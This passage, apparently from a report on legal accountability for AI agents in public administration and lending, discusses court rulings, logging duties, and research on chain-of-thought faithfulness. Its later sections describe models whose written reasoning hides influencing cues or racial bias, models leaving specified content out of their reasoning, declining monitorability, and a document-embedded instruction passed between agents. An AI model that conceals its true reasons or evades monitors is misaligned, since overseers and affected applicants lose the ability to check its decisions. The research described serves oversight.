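Well before officials began using language models, courts had to deal with software that people could not check. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a school district rated teachers with scores that a private company, SAS, calculated from pupils' test results. Low scores could cost teachers their jobs, but SAS kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't recalculate the scores. The teachers claimed that this denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, and a federal judge ruled that the claim could go to trial. The case settled before a final ruling, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as they remained unverifiable.

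Mr Horvat can compare every document the language-model agent read with the facts, which the teachers could not do for SAS's scores. But the agent's decision would be harder to check in another respect, because the agent, unlike SAS, has no formula for recalculating the result.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho who received care through Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Their care budgets fell after the state began calculating them with a new tool, whose formula it at first treated as a trade secret. In 2016 a federal judge held that the tool violated due process, partly because it relied on unreliable data and partly because people could not properly understand or challenge their budgets. Once the formula was available, experts could examine it and find its faults. An authority that uses an agent would need other evidence of the agent's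 reliability, such as its results on several hundred past cases that experienced officials decided correctly.

The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, went further in its AERIUS ruling of May 2017. Dutch authorities used the AERIUS software to calculate how much nitrogen from livestock farms would reach protected nature areas, and granted permits on that basis. The court warned that such software can become a "black box" for people who want to challenge a decision, and leave them at a disadvantage in court. It required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations fully, in good time and without waiting for anyone to ask. (When the court struck down the nitrogen programme itself in 2019, it did so under nature protection law.)

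An authority that uses an AI agent could publish the agent's instructions, tools, model version and test results, but not a list of the model's assumptions, because nobody has one. If the agent tends to infer from high electricity use that two people live together, the authority may discover this only after reading many refusals.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged the collection of air passengers' data. An EU directive lets authorities compare this data with "pre-determined criteria" to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that because the criteria must be set in advance, authorities cannot use self-learning systems that can change the assessment without human involvement. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible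 to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive people of an effective judicial remedy.

In decision 2018-765 DC, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law allowing administrative authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. It upheld the law on certain conditions. The authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. It therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

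A vendor could reply that a language model does not learn on the job, because the model's numbers stay the same until the vendor releases a new version. This is a fair answer to the ban on self-revision, although an agent that carries notes from one case to the next comes closer to what the French ruling forbids. The vendor's reply doesn't address the rest of either ruling. Nobody had decided in advance that electricity use should count against Mr Horvat, since the agent chose that criterion while handling his case. The CJEU was interpreting one directive about air travel, so its ban does not automatically extend to housing benefit, but the French conditions do cover benefits. A French authority that can't explain in detail how its agent treated an applicant should not let the agent decide alone, though it could still help an official.

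### The cancelled humanities grants

The most important ruling so far on officials who use a language model comes from New York. In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and culture. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government chose which grants to end.

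The president had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two employees of DOGE, a cost-cutting body in the president's executive office, took over a grant review that NEH staff had begun. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, include an explanation and be under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets used to select grants for cancellation, together with ratings by NEH staff.

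ChatGPT answered one question about each grant and took no further steps, so it was not working as an agent here. But it gave short reasons of the kind an agent might produce. It answered yes for a project that planned discussions about Chinese American veterans, saying the project would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a project that offered war literature to veterans and others in West Texas, saying the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the answers differed because of the veterans' race.

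The grantees received other reasons. One version of the letter stated that the grant no longer served the NEH's needs and priorities, that it materially failed to comply with its terms, and that the agency was redirecting money to the president's agenda. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. Yet the judge found that the cancellations were not based on findings that individual recipients had broken the terms of their grants, and that 1,057 grants ended solely because DOGE had linked them to DEI.

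The grantees learned about ChatGPT's role only because they sued. In a case under the APA, the government must give the court the administrative record, which consists of the materials that the decision-makers considered. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. McMahon (2025), in *Order*, called this record "far from complete" and found that the government had not reviewed the relevant files in good faith. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. McMahon later explained that without them, the court could not have determined whether the stated justifications reflected the actual decision.

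In May 2026 the judge ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She did not decide the claims under the APA, because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear them. The judgment therefore does not establish that a chatbot's one-line answer breaches the duty to give reasons, although her treatment of the record relies on the same ban on after-the-fact justification as *Chenery*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government appealed on 6 July 2026 and the case is ongoing.

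The judgment clearly holds the government responsible for the model's output. The government had played down ChatGPT's part in the classifications. McMahon answered that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

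This is stricter than some private-law comparisons. Reed and colleagues, who write about regulated firms, consider treating an AI system like a human agent or a machine. They point out that responsibility for either depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the user took. Under McMahon's reasoning, an authority that has adopted a model's answer would gain little by showing that it took precautions or could not have foreseen the risk. Her ruling leaves open what happens if an agent refuses a benefit by itself, against its instructions, and no official adopts the result.

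A year earlier, another federal judge had allowed a request to complete the record on "AI Use" in a case about other cancelled grants (Young, 2025, *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*). The order does not show whether officials had used AI. The judge also required the government to include its termination forms, on the ground that "guidance" is not "deliberation". By the same logic, a prompt that tells a model how to classify applications should probably be in the record too.

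Officials also use language models to write up what they have already done. In November 2025 Judge Sara Ellis in Chicago described body-camera footage in which an immigration agent gave ChatGPT a brief description and some images and asked it to write a use-of-force report. She thought this might explain why such reports were inaccurate. A report written this way can contain reasons the officer never had, even if it is ready within minutes of the event.

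Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* connects the humanities ruling with plans to use language models to repeal many federal regulations with barely any human oversight. *State Farm* was about an agency that dropped a regulation without adequate reasons, so a challenge to such repeals could lead a court to decide the question McMahon left open.

### Whether a machine's refusal is a decision

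The letters to the grantees carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who had the legal power to act for the agency. He had tried to save some of the grants, and had written to DOGE that "it's your decision". He did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. McMahon held that McDonald's signature did not turn DOGE's decision into the NEH's. An official who signs an AI agent's refusals without considering them could face the same objection, because the law gave her the power to decide and she did not use it.

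An Australian case raises the more basic question of whether there is a decision at all if no person made one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter telling Mr Pintarich that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. He paid it. The tax office then demanded more interest and argued that nobody had decided to waive it. Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court agreed. They held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it, and that the officer had not reached one. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, objected that the legal concept of a decision has to reflect how authorities now work.

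The majority's view makes official letters unreliable, because an authority could disown a favourable one after a person has acted on it. If an agent's refusal is not a decision, Mr Horvat's application is still unanswered, and he could ask a court to order the city to decide. But he might have trouble appealing, because there would be no decision to appeal against and no reasons to demand. Kerr's approach serves people better in both situations because it holds the authority to what it told them.

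Legislation can settle in advance whether an automated decision is legally valid. Australian social security law allows computer programs to make decisions and treats these as decisions of the responsible official. German law permits a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. The German restriction suits calculations with fixed rules, but authorities are likely to want agents for cases that require weighing evidence or choosing between permitted outcomes. Legislation that makes an agent's decision valid also doesn't supply the reasons for it.

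Australia has been considering broader reform since Robodebt, a scheme that used averaged income data to claim debts from benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. A person refused by an agent will be able to learn from the policy that software was probably involved, but not why it refused them.

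## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

People may learn from a privacy policy that software helped to refuse them, but they can learn why only from a record of their own case. Asking the model afterwards cannot replace that record, as Mr Horvat's case showed. If the organisation did not save something at the time, it may be impossible to recover.

### What the record has to contain

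Most software already keeps logs, but usually for engineers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of a log showing that a request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. This helps engineers find a slow server. Someone investigating a disputed decision needs to know why the agent acted, which source, model, memory, permission and tool it used, who approved the action, and what changed as a result.

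For Ms Novak's loan, the bank would have to save the following items.

| What to save | What the bank cannot answer without it |
|---|---|
| The application, credit file and bank statements as the agent received them | Did the agent misread a figure, or has someone corrected the file since? |
| The agent's instructions and its list of tools | Did the bank tell the agent to research employers? |
| The model version and settings | Did this model also make other decisions that turned out to be wrong? |
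| The written reasoning, in whatever form the bank receives it | Which grounds did the model give before it refused? |
| Every tool call and result, including errors and unopened search results | Did the search at step 5 also find a page about the right company? |
| A copy of each web page | What did the news article say that day? |
| The lending policy in force at the time | Was the deduction from her income optional? |
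| Each hand-off between agents, with the subordinate agent's own trace | Why was her fraud score 41? |
| Any human approval, with what the person saw and when | Did a clerk see the article, or only the letter? |

The bank should copy every page the agent visits, because it can't know in advance which ones will matter. At step 6, for example, the agent found nothing useful on the employer's website. Suppose Ms Novak complains four months later, and the site now has a notice that the firm has no connection with the company of the same name that is cutting jobs. If the notice was there when the agent visited, the agent overlooked plain evidence that it had the wrong company, and the bank should look for the same mistake in other files. If the employer added the notice afterwards, the agent had less reason to doubt the article. The bank couldn't tell which had happened from a log with only the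 web address.

A different problem arises when the policy has changed since the decision. If the bank has now made the deduction compulsory, for example, an employee who looks up the current policy would wrongly tell Ms Novak that the agent had no choice.

The record should also show the text the model had at each step. If the agent software replaced the article with a summary before step 12, the bank needs both versions, because the summary may have omitted the name of the town where the other company is based.

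### Written reasoning the bank can't read

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its customers the model's original reasoning. As with Codex, customers can get a summary and an encrypted block, but they must ask for each, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. They send the block back with the next request so that the model can continue its reasoning.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. The customer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty text field. The empty field is the default on Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models, so a bank that doesn't change the setting will save 14 steps without any readable reasoning. Google introduced a similar arrangement for its Gemini models in 2025, with optional summaries and encrypted signatures.

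A summary is weaker evidence than the original. Suppose the summary of Ms Novak's case mentions the late payment, the fraud score and the tight budget, but not the article. The bank can't tell whether the model left the article out of its reasoning or the summarising model cut it. (Whether the original text would have been true is a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

The bank can't easily get around this by asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the final answer. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such requests. The bank can have the agent list the facts it relied on, but that list would be a new stated reason, not a copy of the reasoning.

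The encrypted block is still worth saving because it contains the full reasoning. Anthropic's servers can decrypt it, so a data protection authority could ask the company for the contents. But Anthropic describes decryption only as a way of continuing a conversation. Only Fable 5.2 and its sister model, Mythos 5.2, can read blocks from Fable 5.2, and only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. If both models are retired and no later model can read their blocks, the bank may have a file that nobody can open.

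The CJEU requires the bank to give Ms Novak an account of the procedure "actually applied", whatever the model's supplier chooses to disclose. If the bank can't read the model's reasoning, it must work out the reasons from the rest of the trace and from tests. Alternatively, it could run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own servers and save every word it produces. It would then have to maintain and secure the model itself, and might have to accept a less capable one.

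### Logging duties and their dates

The AI Act's logging rules offer Ms Novak limited help. *Article 12* of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, or to the deployer's own monitoring. The article does not mention explaining a decision to the person affected.

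It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't specify what a lending agent's log must contain, so a log could arguably comply without a copy of the news article.

Providers must keep these logs under Article 19 (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and deployers have a matching duty under Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires.

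These duties probably don't oblige anyone to keep the reasoning in readable form. The bank controls only the summary and the encrypted block. The model company has the original, at least for a time, but it supplies a general-purpose model and is not the provider of the bank's lending system. If the bank built the agent itself, it is both provider and deployer.

None of the three articles applies to lending yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The exemption for older systems with an unchanged design, which could delay Article 86, also covers logging.

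The bank still needs the records now, because the GDPR already requires it to explain solely automated refusals and to be able to demonstrate that it complies. The American rule, Regulation B, is more concrete. It requires lenders to keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying a consumer. That information would include the article. Applicants have up to five years to sue under the ECOA, so a cautious lender may keep the file longer.

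A written retention policy does not prove that the records exist. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often can't show that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### A cheap log full of private information

Storage costs are no obstacle. If one case takes 60,000 tokens, at about 4 bytes each, its log takes up 240 kilobytes, and the logs for a million cases take up 240 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a common price for cloud storage, keeping them all costs about five dollars a month.

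Careless logging makes the files larger. The prompt grows with every step, so a system that saves each request in full stores the first documents 14 times. If the text grows evenly, one case takes up 450,000 tokens, or 1.8 megabytes. Web pages with pictures add several megabytes. Even at 10 megabytes per case, storing a million cases would cost only about 200 dollars a month.

Privacy is the harder constraint, because the log includes Ms Novak's bank statements. The GDPR allows the bank to keep only the personal data it needs for its purposes, and only for as long as it needs that data. Yet the bank needs evidence that it treated her lawfully, and much of that evidence is personal data.

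Darapaneni and colleagues suggest keeping the structure of every trace for the full legal period but replacing most of the content sooner with a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Altered text would produce a different code. They would keep the content only where the output became a record, for example because someone relied on it, or where the system refused a request or passed it to a reviewer. Employees would see only the parts of a trace that their jobs require, and another log would show who had read the trace.

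If the bank's archive reliably preserves the original bank statements, the trace needs only a reference and a hash to show that the agent read the same file. That isn't enough for the news article, because the newspaper can change or delete it. The bank could use the hash to prove that a copy is genuine, but not to recover the article.

If the bank deleted the content of all approved applications, it would also be unable to check whether the agent had approved other applicants with similar jobs without making the deduction. It could instead keep a random sample of approvals with the names removed. If it approved 700,000 applications and kept 10,000 of those files, it could delete the details of the other 690,000 and still have cases to compare.

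Ms Novak might ask the bank to erase her file. Navaie, in *From Rights to Runtime*, notes that deletion has to reach transcripts, summaries, caches, partners' tools and eventually backups, and would issue a receipt only after all the downstream systems have confirmed it. The GDPR lets the bank keep the data it needs for legal claims, which will often include records of a recent refusal, but this would not justify keeping every trace forever.

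She might also ask to see the log itself. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a man who was both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data. The CJEU held that people can learn when and why a company consulted their data, but not which employees did so, unless they need the names to exercise their rights. By the same reasoning, Ms Novak could ask when the agent opened her bank statements and for what purpose.

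The model's remarks about Ms Novak are probably her personal data too. In a case about an accountancy exam (C-434/16, 2017), the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. A bank could cite an earlier ruling on immigration files (C-141/12, 2014), which held that an official's legal analysis was not itself personal data. That ruling might cover a passage interpreting the lending policy, but it would hardly cover a sentence saying that her job is insecure. The bank should therefore assume that she may read any readable reasoning it keeps, subject to the procedure for trade secrets.

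### Why a saved run may not repeat itself

Suppose the bank has saved everything and runs the agent again to confirm the refusal. This time the agent might approve the loan, even though nothing about Ms Novak has changed.

One cause is deliberate randomness. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers could traditionally reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, with zero making the software always pick the most likely token. Anthropic's recent models reject any temperature other than the default, and from the 21 October 2026 version of its programming interface onward, any request that sets a temperature fails on every model. Microsoft documents a "seed", a number meant to make the random choices repeatable, but promises only its best effort. Its servers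 also return a fingerprint that customers can monitor for changes to the system.

Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt can produce different texts. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

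Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in September 2025. They sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the size of the group no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software.

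The differences can affect accuracy as well as wording. Also in 2025, Jiayi Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at a temperature of zero on different numbers and types of processors. Its accuracy varied by up to 9 per cent and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

An agent has more opportunities to diverge. If each of the 14 steps had an independent 1 per cent chance of going differently, about 13 per cent of repeat runs would differ from the original.

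The rest of the system changes too. By the time Ms Novak complains, the supplier may have retired the model, and the search engine will have new results. When the bank reruns the decision, it can replace the live tools with the results it saved, which works as long as the agent makes the same requests. If the agent searches for "Novak employer reviews" and didn't do so the first time, the bank has no saved result to return.

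With Anthropic's newer models, if someone changes the instructions, the list of tools or an earlier message, any saved reasoning after the change fails a check, and the request may return an error. So if the bank removes the article from the saved run, it can't keep the later reasoning and has to rerun the agent from that point.

The record made during the original run is better evidence of what the agent did than a repeat run. A repeat run can end in approval even if the record of a refusal is accurate, or end in refusal for different reasons. To protect the record against later editing, the bank could give an outside body a hash of each trace on the day of the decision.

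### Record formats and how well they work

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for AI agents. They give each model request and tool call its own entry and can link the entries of several agents into one trace, which makes hand-offs easier to follow. As of late 2025, though, software following these conventions did not record the text of prompts and answers, which may be sensitive or very long, unless the developer switched this on. With the default settings, the bank would learn that the agent opened a web page at step 7, but not what the page said.

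Navaie's format is designed to show where personal data went. For each step, it records the tool, the data fields exchanged, the purpose and legal basis, the region and the outcome. Navaie would use the same trace to comply with the GDPR and the AI Act's logging duty. Ms Novak could learn from such a trace that the search engine received her employer's name, but the trace wouldn't explain the refusal unless the bank also kept the search results.

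The decision-action lineage that Darapaneni and colleagues propose comes closer to what she needs. It records every stage and hand-off in a case, from the source data to the decision, its effects and any later use of the outcome. In their example, a document attached to a citizen's complaint contains an instruction to pay a refund, and one agent passes the instruction to another as though an official had ordered it. The hand-off entry shows that the instruction came from a retrieved document, that the second agent asked for permission to pay, and that the system refused. If one agent told another that Ms Novak's job was insecure, a similar entry would let the bank see that the claim came from a web page. The format's minimum fields include only a hash of the reasoning, so the bank would have to save the text separately.

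The book's test of trace-based diagnosis used 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes. A simple rule used the trace to classify each error as either a failure to find the right text or a contradiction of it, and was correct in 91 per cent of cases. The researchers planted the causes themselves, and real errors may be less clear-cut.

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines an explanation with the evidence for it and the results of checks on its reliability. For Ms Novak, the packet might contain the bank's letter, the article, the two calculations and the result of a run without the article.

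They tested the diagnosis of failed runs on 50 airline service tasks and 33 web tasks, without telling the checking model the outcome. Their finding about agents that lost track of their task comes from the airline tasks and is based on few runs. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. Only two web tasks succeeded, too few for a useful comparison. The checking model also reported incorrect tool use more often in successful airline runs than in failed ones, so an error in a trace may have had no effect on the result. They did not test whether a packet would give a refused applicant the true reason.

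A bank can test its own records more directly by giving the saved file from a year-old refusal to an employee who has never seen the case and can't access the web or the current lending policy. She would try to work out what the agent read, which rules applied, what it chose to do and who approved the result. If she can't tell whether the deduction was optional, the bank has found a gap it can close for future cases, but not for that one.

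## Using the agent's written reasoning as evidence

Suppose the bank has kept Ms Novak's complete file, including everything the model wrote before it refused her loan. The employee who handles her complaint finds three grounds in that text: a late card payment, a middling fraud score and a tight budget. These are the real reasons only if they caused the refusal, although their timing makes them look like better evidence than an explanation written after she complained. In this invented case they didn't cause it, because without the news article the agent would have approved the loan. A real bank wouldn't know that and couldn't find it out by reading the text more carefully.

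### Planting a cue

Researchers get around this problem by creating cases in which they know the cause. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. Then they ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the cue is almost certainly why, and faithful reasoning would mention it. The researchers count how often the written reasoning for switched answers mentions the cue.

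In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to choose A for new questions and gave other reasons for choosing it. Across 13 sets of questions, cues like this lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer a cue suggested, and only one mentioned the cue.

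Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. They used six kinds of cue, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Both models mentioned the cue less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the cue was also longer on average, so long, detailed reasoning isn't necessarily complete.

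Newer tests introduce influences that an agent might encounter in its work. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives a model stored notes about a user that can sway its recommendations. A second model reads the first model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and tries to detect the influence.

When a model seldom mentions the factors that influenced it, a factor's absence from the written reasoning is only weak evidence that it had no influence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an improper factor influenced a decision. The model mentions such a factor in 25 per cent of the cases where it had an influence, and never otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention the factor, the chance that it had an influence falls only to 0.375 / 0.875, or about 43 per cent.

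### Reasoning that makes no difference

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed too. They cut the text short after each sentence, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with rows of dots. If a model gives the same answer after losing most of its reasoning, it had probably already settled on that answer.

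The results depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on easy school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems. The model answered 96 per cent of the easy science questions correctly with or without written reasoning, while the reasoning raised its algebra score from 28 to 43 per cent. The model seems to have relied on the reasoning most when it needed it to answer correctly. A set of logic questions was an exception, because the reasoning often changed those answers but barely improved accuracy. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

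A loan decision includes tasks that require working and tasks that don't. The agent has to calculate what remains of Ms Novak's salary, and an error in that calculation would probably affect the result. It can judge her a poor risk without any working, so what it writes about that judgment may have no effect on the decision. Even reasoning that does affect the answer may be incomplete, and Lanham and colleagues don't claim that passing their test proves faithfulness.

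### The same question in reverse

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without artificial interventions such as planted cues or deliberate mistakes. It asked 15 models to compare two things, then asked the same question with the order reversed. It did this for 4,834 pairs of questions, asking each question ten times.

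One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. It should then have answered yes when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. But it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering "no" and produced an argument to fit.

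By the researchers' criteria, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13 per cent of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, on only two pairs (0.04 per cent). In Chen's study, the same Claude model left out three-quarters of the planted cues. The two results are compatible because Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs, including the many with no hidden bias, whereas Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a cue had changed the answer. A bank that quoted the lower figure to a court would not be answering Ms Novak's question.

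Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, which could produce the same pattern without any rationalising. However, they found traces of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began, which is evidence against that explanation. They also warn that consistent answers don't prove that reasoning is faithful, although faithful reasoning requires them.

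All these figures are averages, but a court has to judge a single text. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tries to assess individual cases and distinguishes two faults. A model may construct its argument to justify an answer it has already chosen, or it may write steps that sound coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. Ms Novak's text could have either fault.

### Job applicants with different names

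*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested decisions much closer to hers. Models screened real CVs from IT workers and decided whether to invite each candidate to an interview. The names were changed so that the same CV seemed to come from a Black or a white candidate, or from a man or a woman. Each prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

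With a bare prompt, the warnings kept the gaps between groups close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for the model Mistral Small. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Letting the commercial models reason first removed the measurable gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

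The researchers searched the models' reasoning for references to race or gender and also had GPT-4o read it, but neither method found any. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a setting where Black and female candidates had an advantage of 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. The reasoning never mentioned this and justified the decisions in neutral terms.

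Some of the 63 decisions may have flipped by chance, since a model can decide differently when it reads the same CV twice. But random flips would not consistently favour the same groups, so the names must have determined at least some of the results. A rejected candidate who obtained the reasoning would find a sensible professional assessment and no hint that a different name would have led to an interview.

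Hiding the names would not be enough to remove the bias. When the researchers used anonymous CVs that mentioned an alumni network, the models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to remove the influence inside the model. As a language model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers averaged these vectors over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gave them a direction *u* along which the vectors vary with race. They also calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. During screening, they replaced each vector *v* with

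*v′* = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* extends along *u*. Because *u* has length one, the new vector extends exactly *b* along *u*, so every candidate sits at the midpoint. The rest of the vector stays the same. The researchers made the same correction for gender, at every token and in every layer of the model.

The correction usually cut the gaps to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. It also worked for the college affiliations. The correction lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma-3 models. A cruder version, which deleted the direction, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The study covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description.

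An employer can apply this remedy only to a model whose internal numbers it can change, which excludes the commercial models in the study. Someone also has to suspect that race is affecting decisions before they can correct for it, so the method would not have found the news article in Ms Novak's case. The remedy makes the decision fairer by reducing the influence of race, but it doesn't make the written reasoning more faithful, because the text would still omit any influence that remained.

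### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Since those studies, models have become better at working things out without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

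The institute gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved problems that take at most about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated roughly 15 to 40 minutes on a wider set of tasks. Its authors had earlier predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

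Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for ordinary use. A bank that told its agent not to discuss web sources could still damage its own evidence.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's written reasoning reveals its behaviour. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to general progress, because models that predict text better after their first stage of training can work out more without writing it down. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies, but expects written reasoning to become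 less revealing as models improve.

If Ms Novak's case would take a loan officer half an hour, a current model might be able to weigh it up without writing out its reasoning. It would still have to open the bank statements and the article to know what they say. The tool calls would therefore remain in the trace, but the bank could lose the written reasoning that connects them.

Developers may be able to slow this down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output. It helped both with models whose reasoning had become less revealing and with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour, but it does less for Ms Novak, because someone could predict a refusal perfectly from reasoning that gives the wrong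 grounds for it.

### Fourteen steps instead of one

Most of these experiments concern a single answer, but Ms Novak's agent took 14 steps. Syed and colleagues list compounding errors over a sequence of steps first among the features that distinguish agents. The same arithmetic applies to explanations. If the reasoning at each step has a 95 per cent chance of being faithful, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 14 are faithful is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance across the whole case, each step would need a 99.6 per cent chance.

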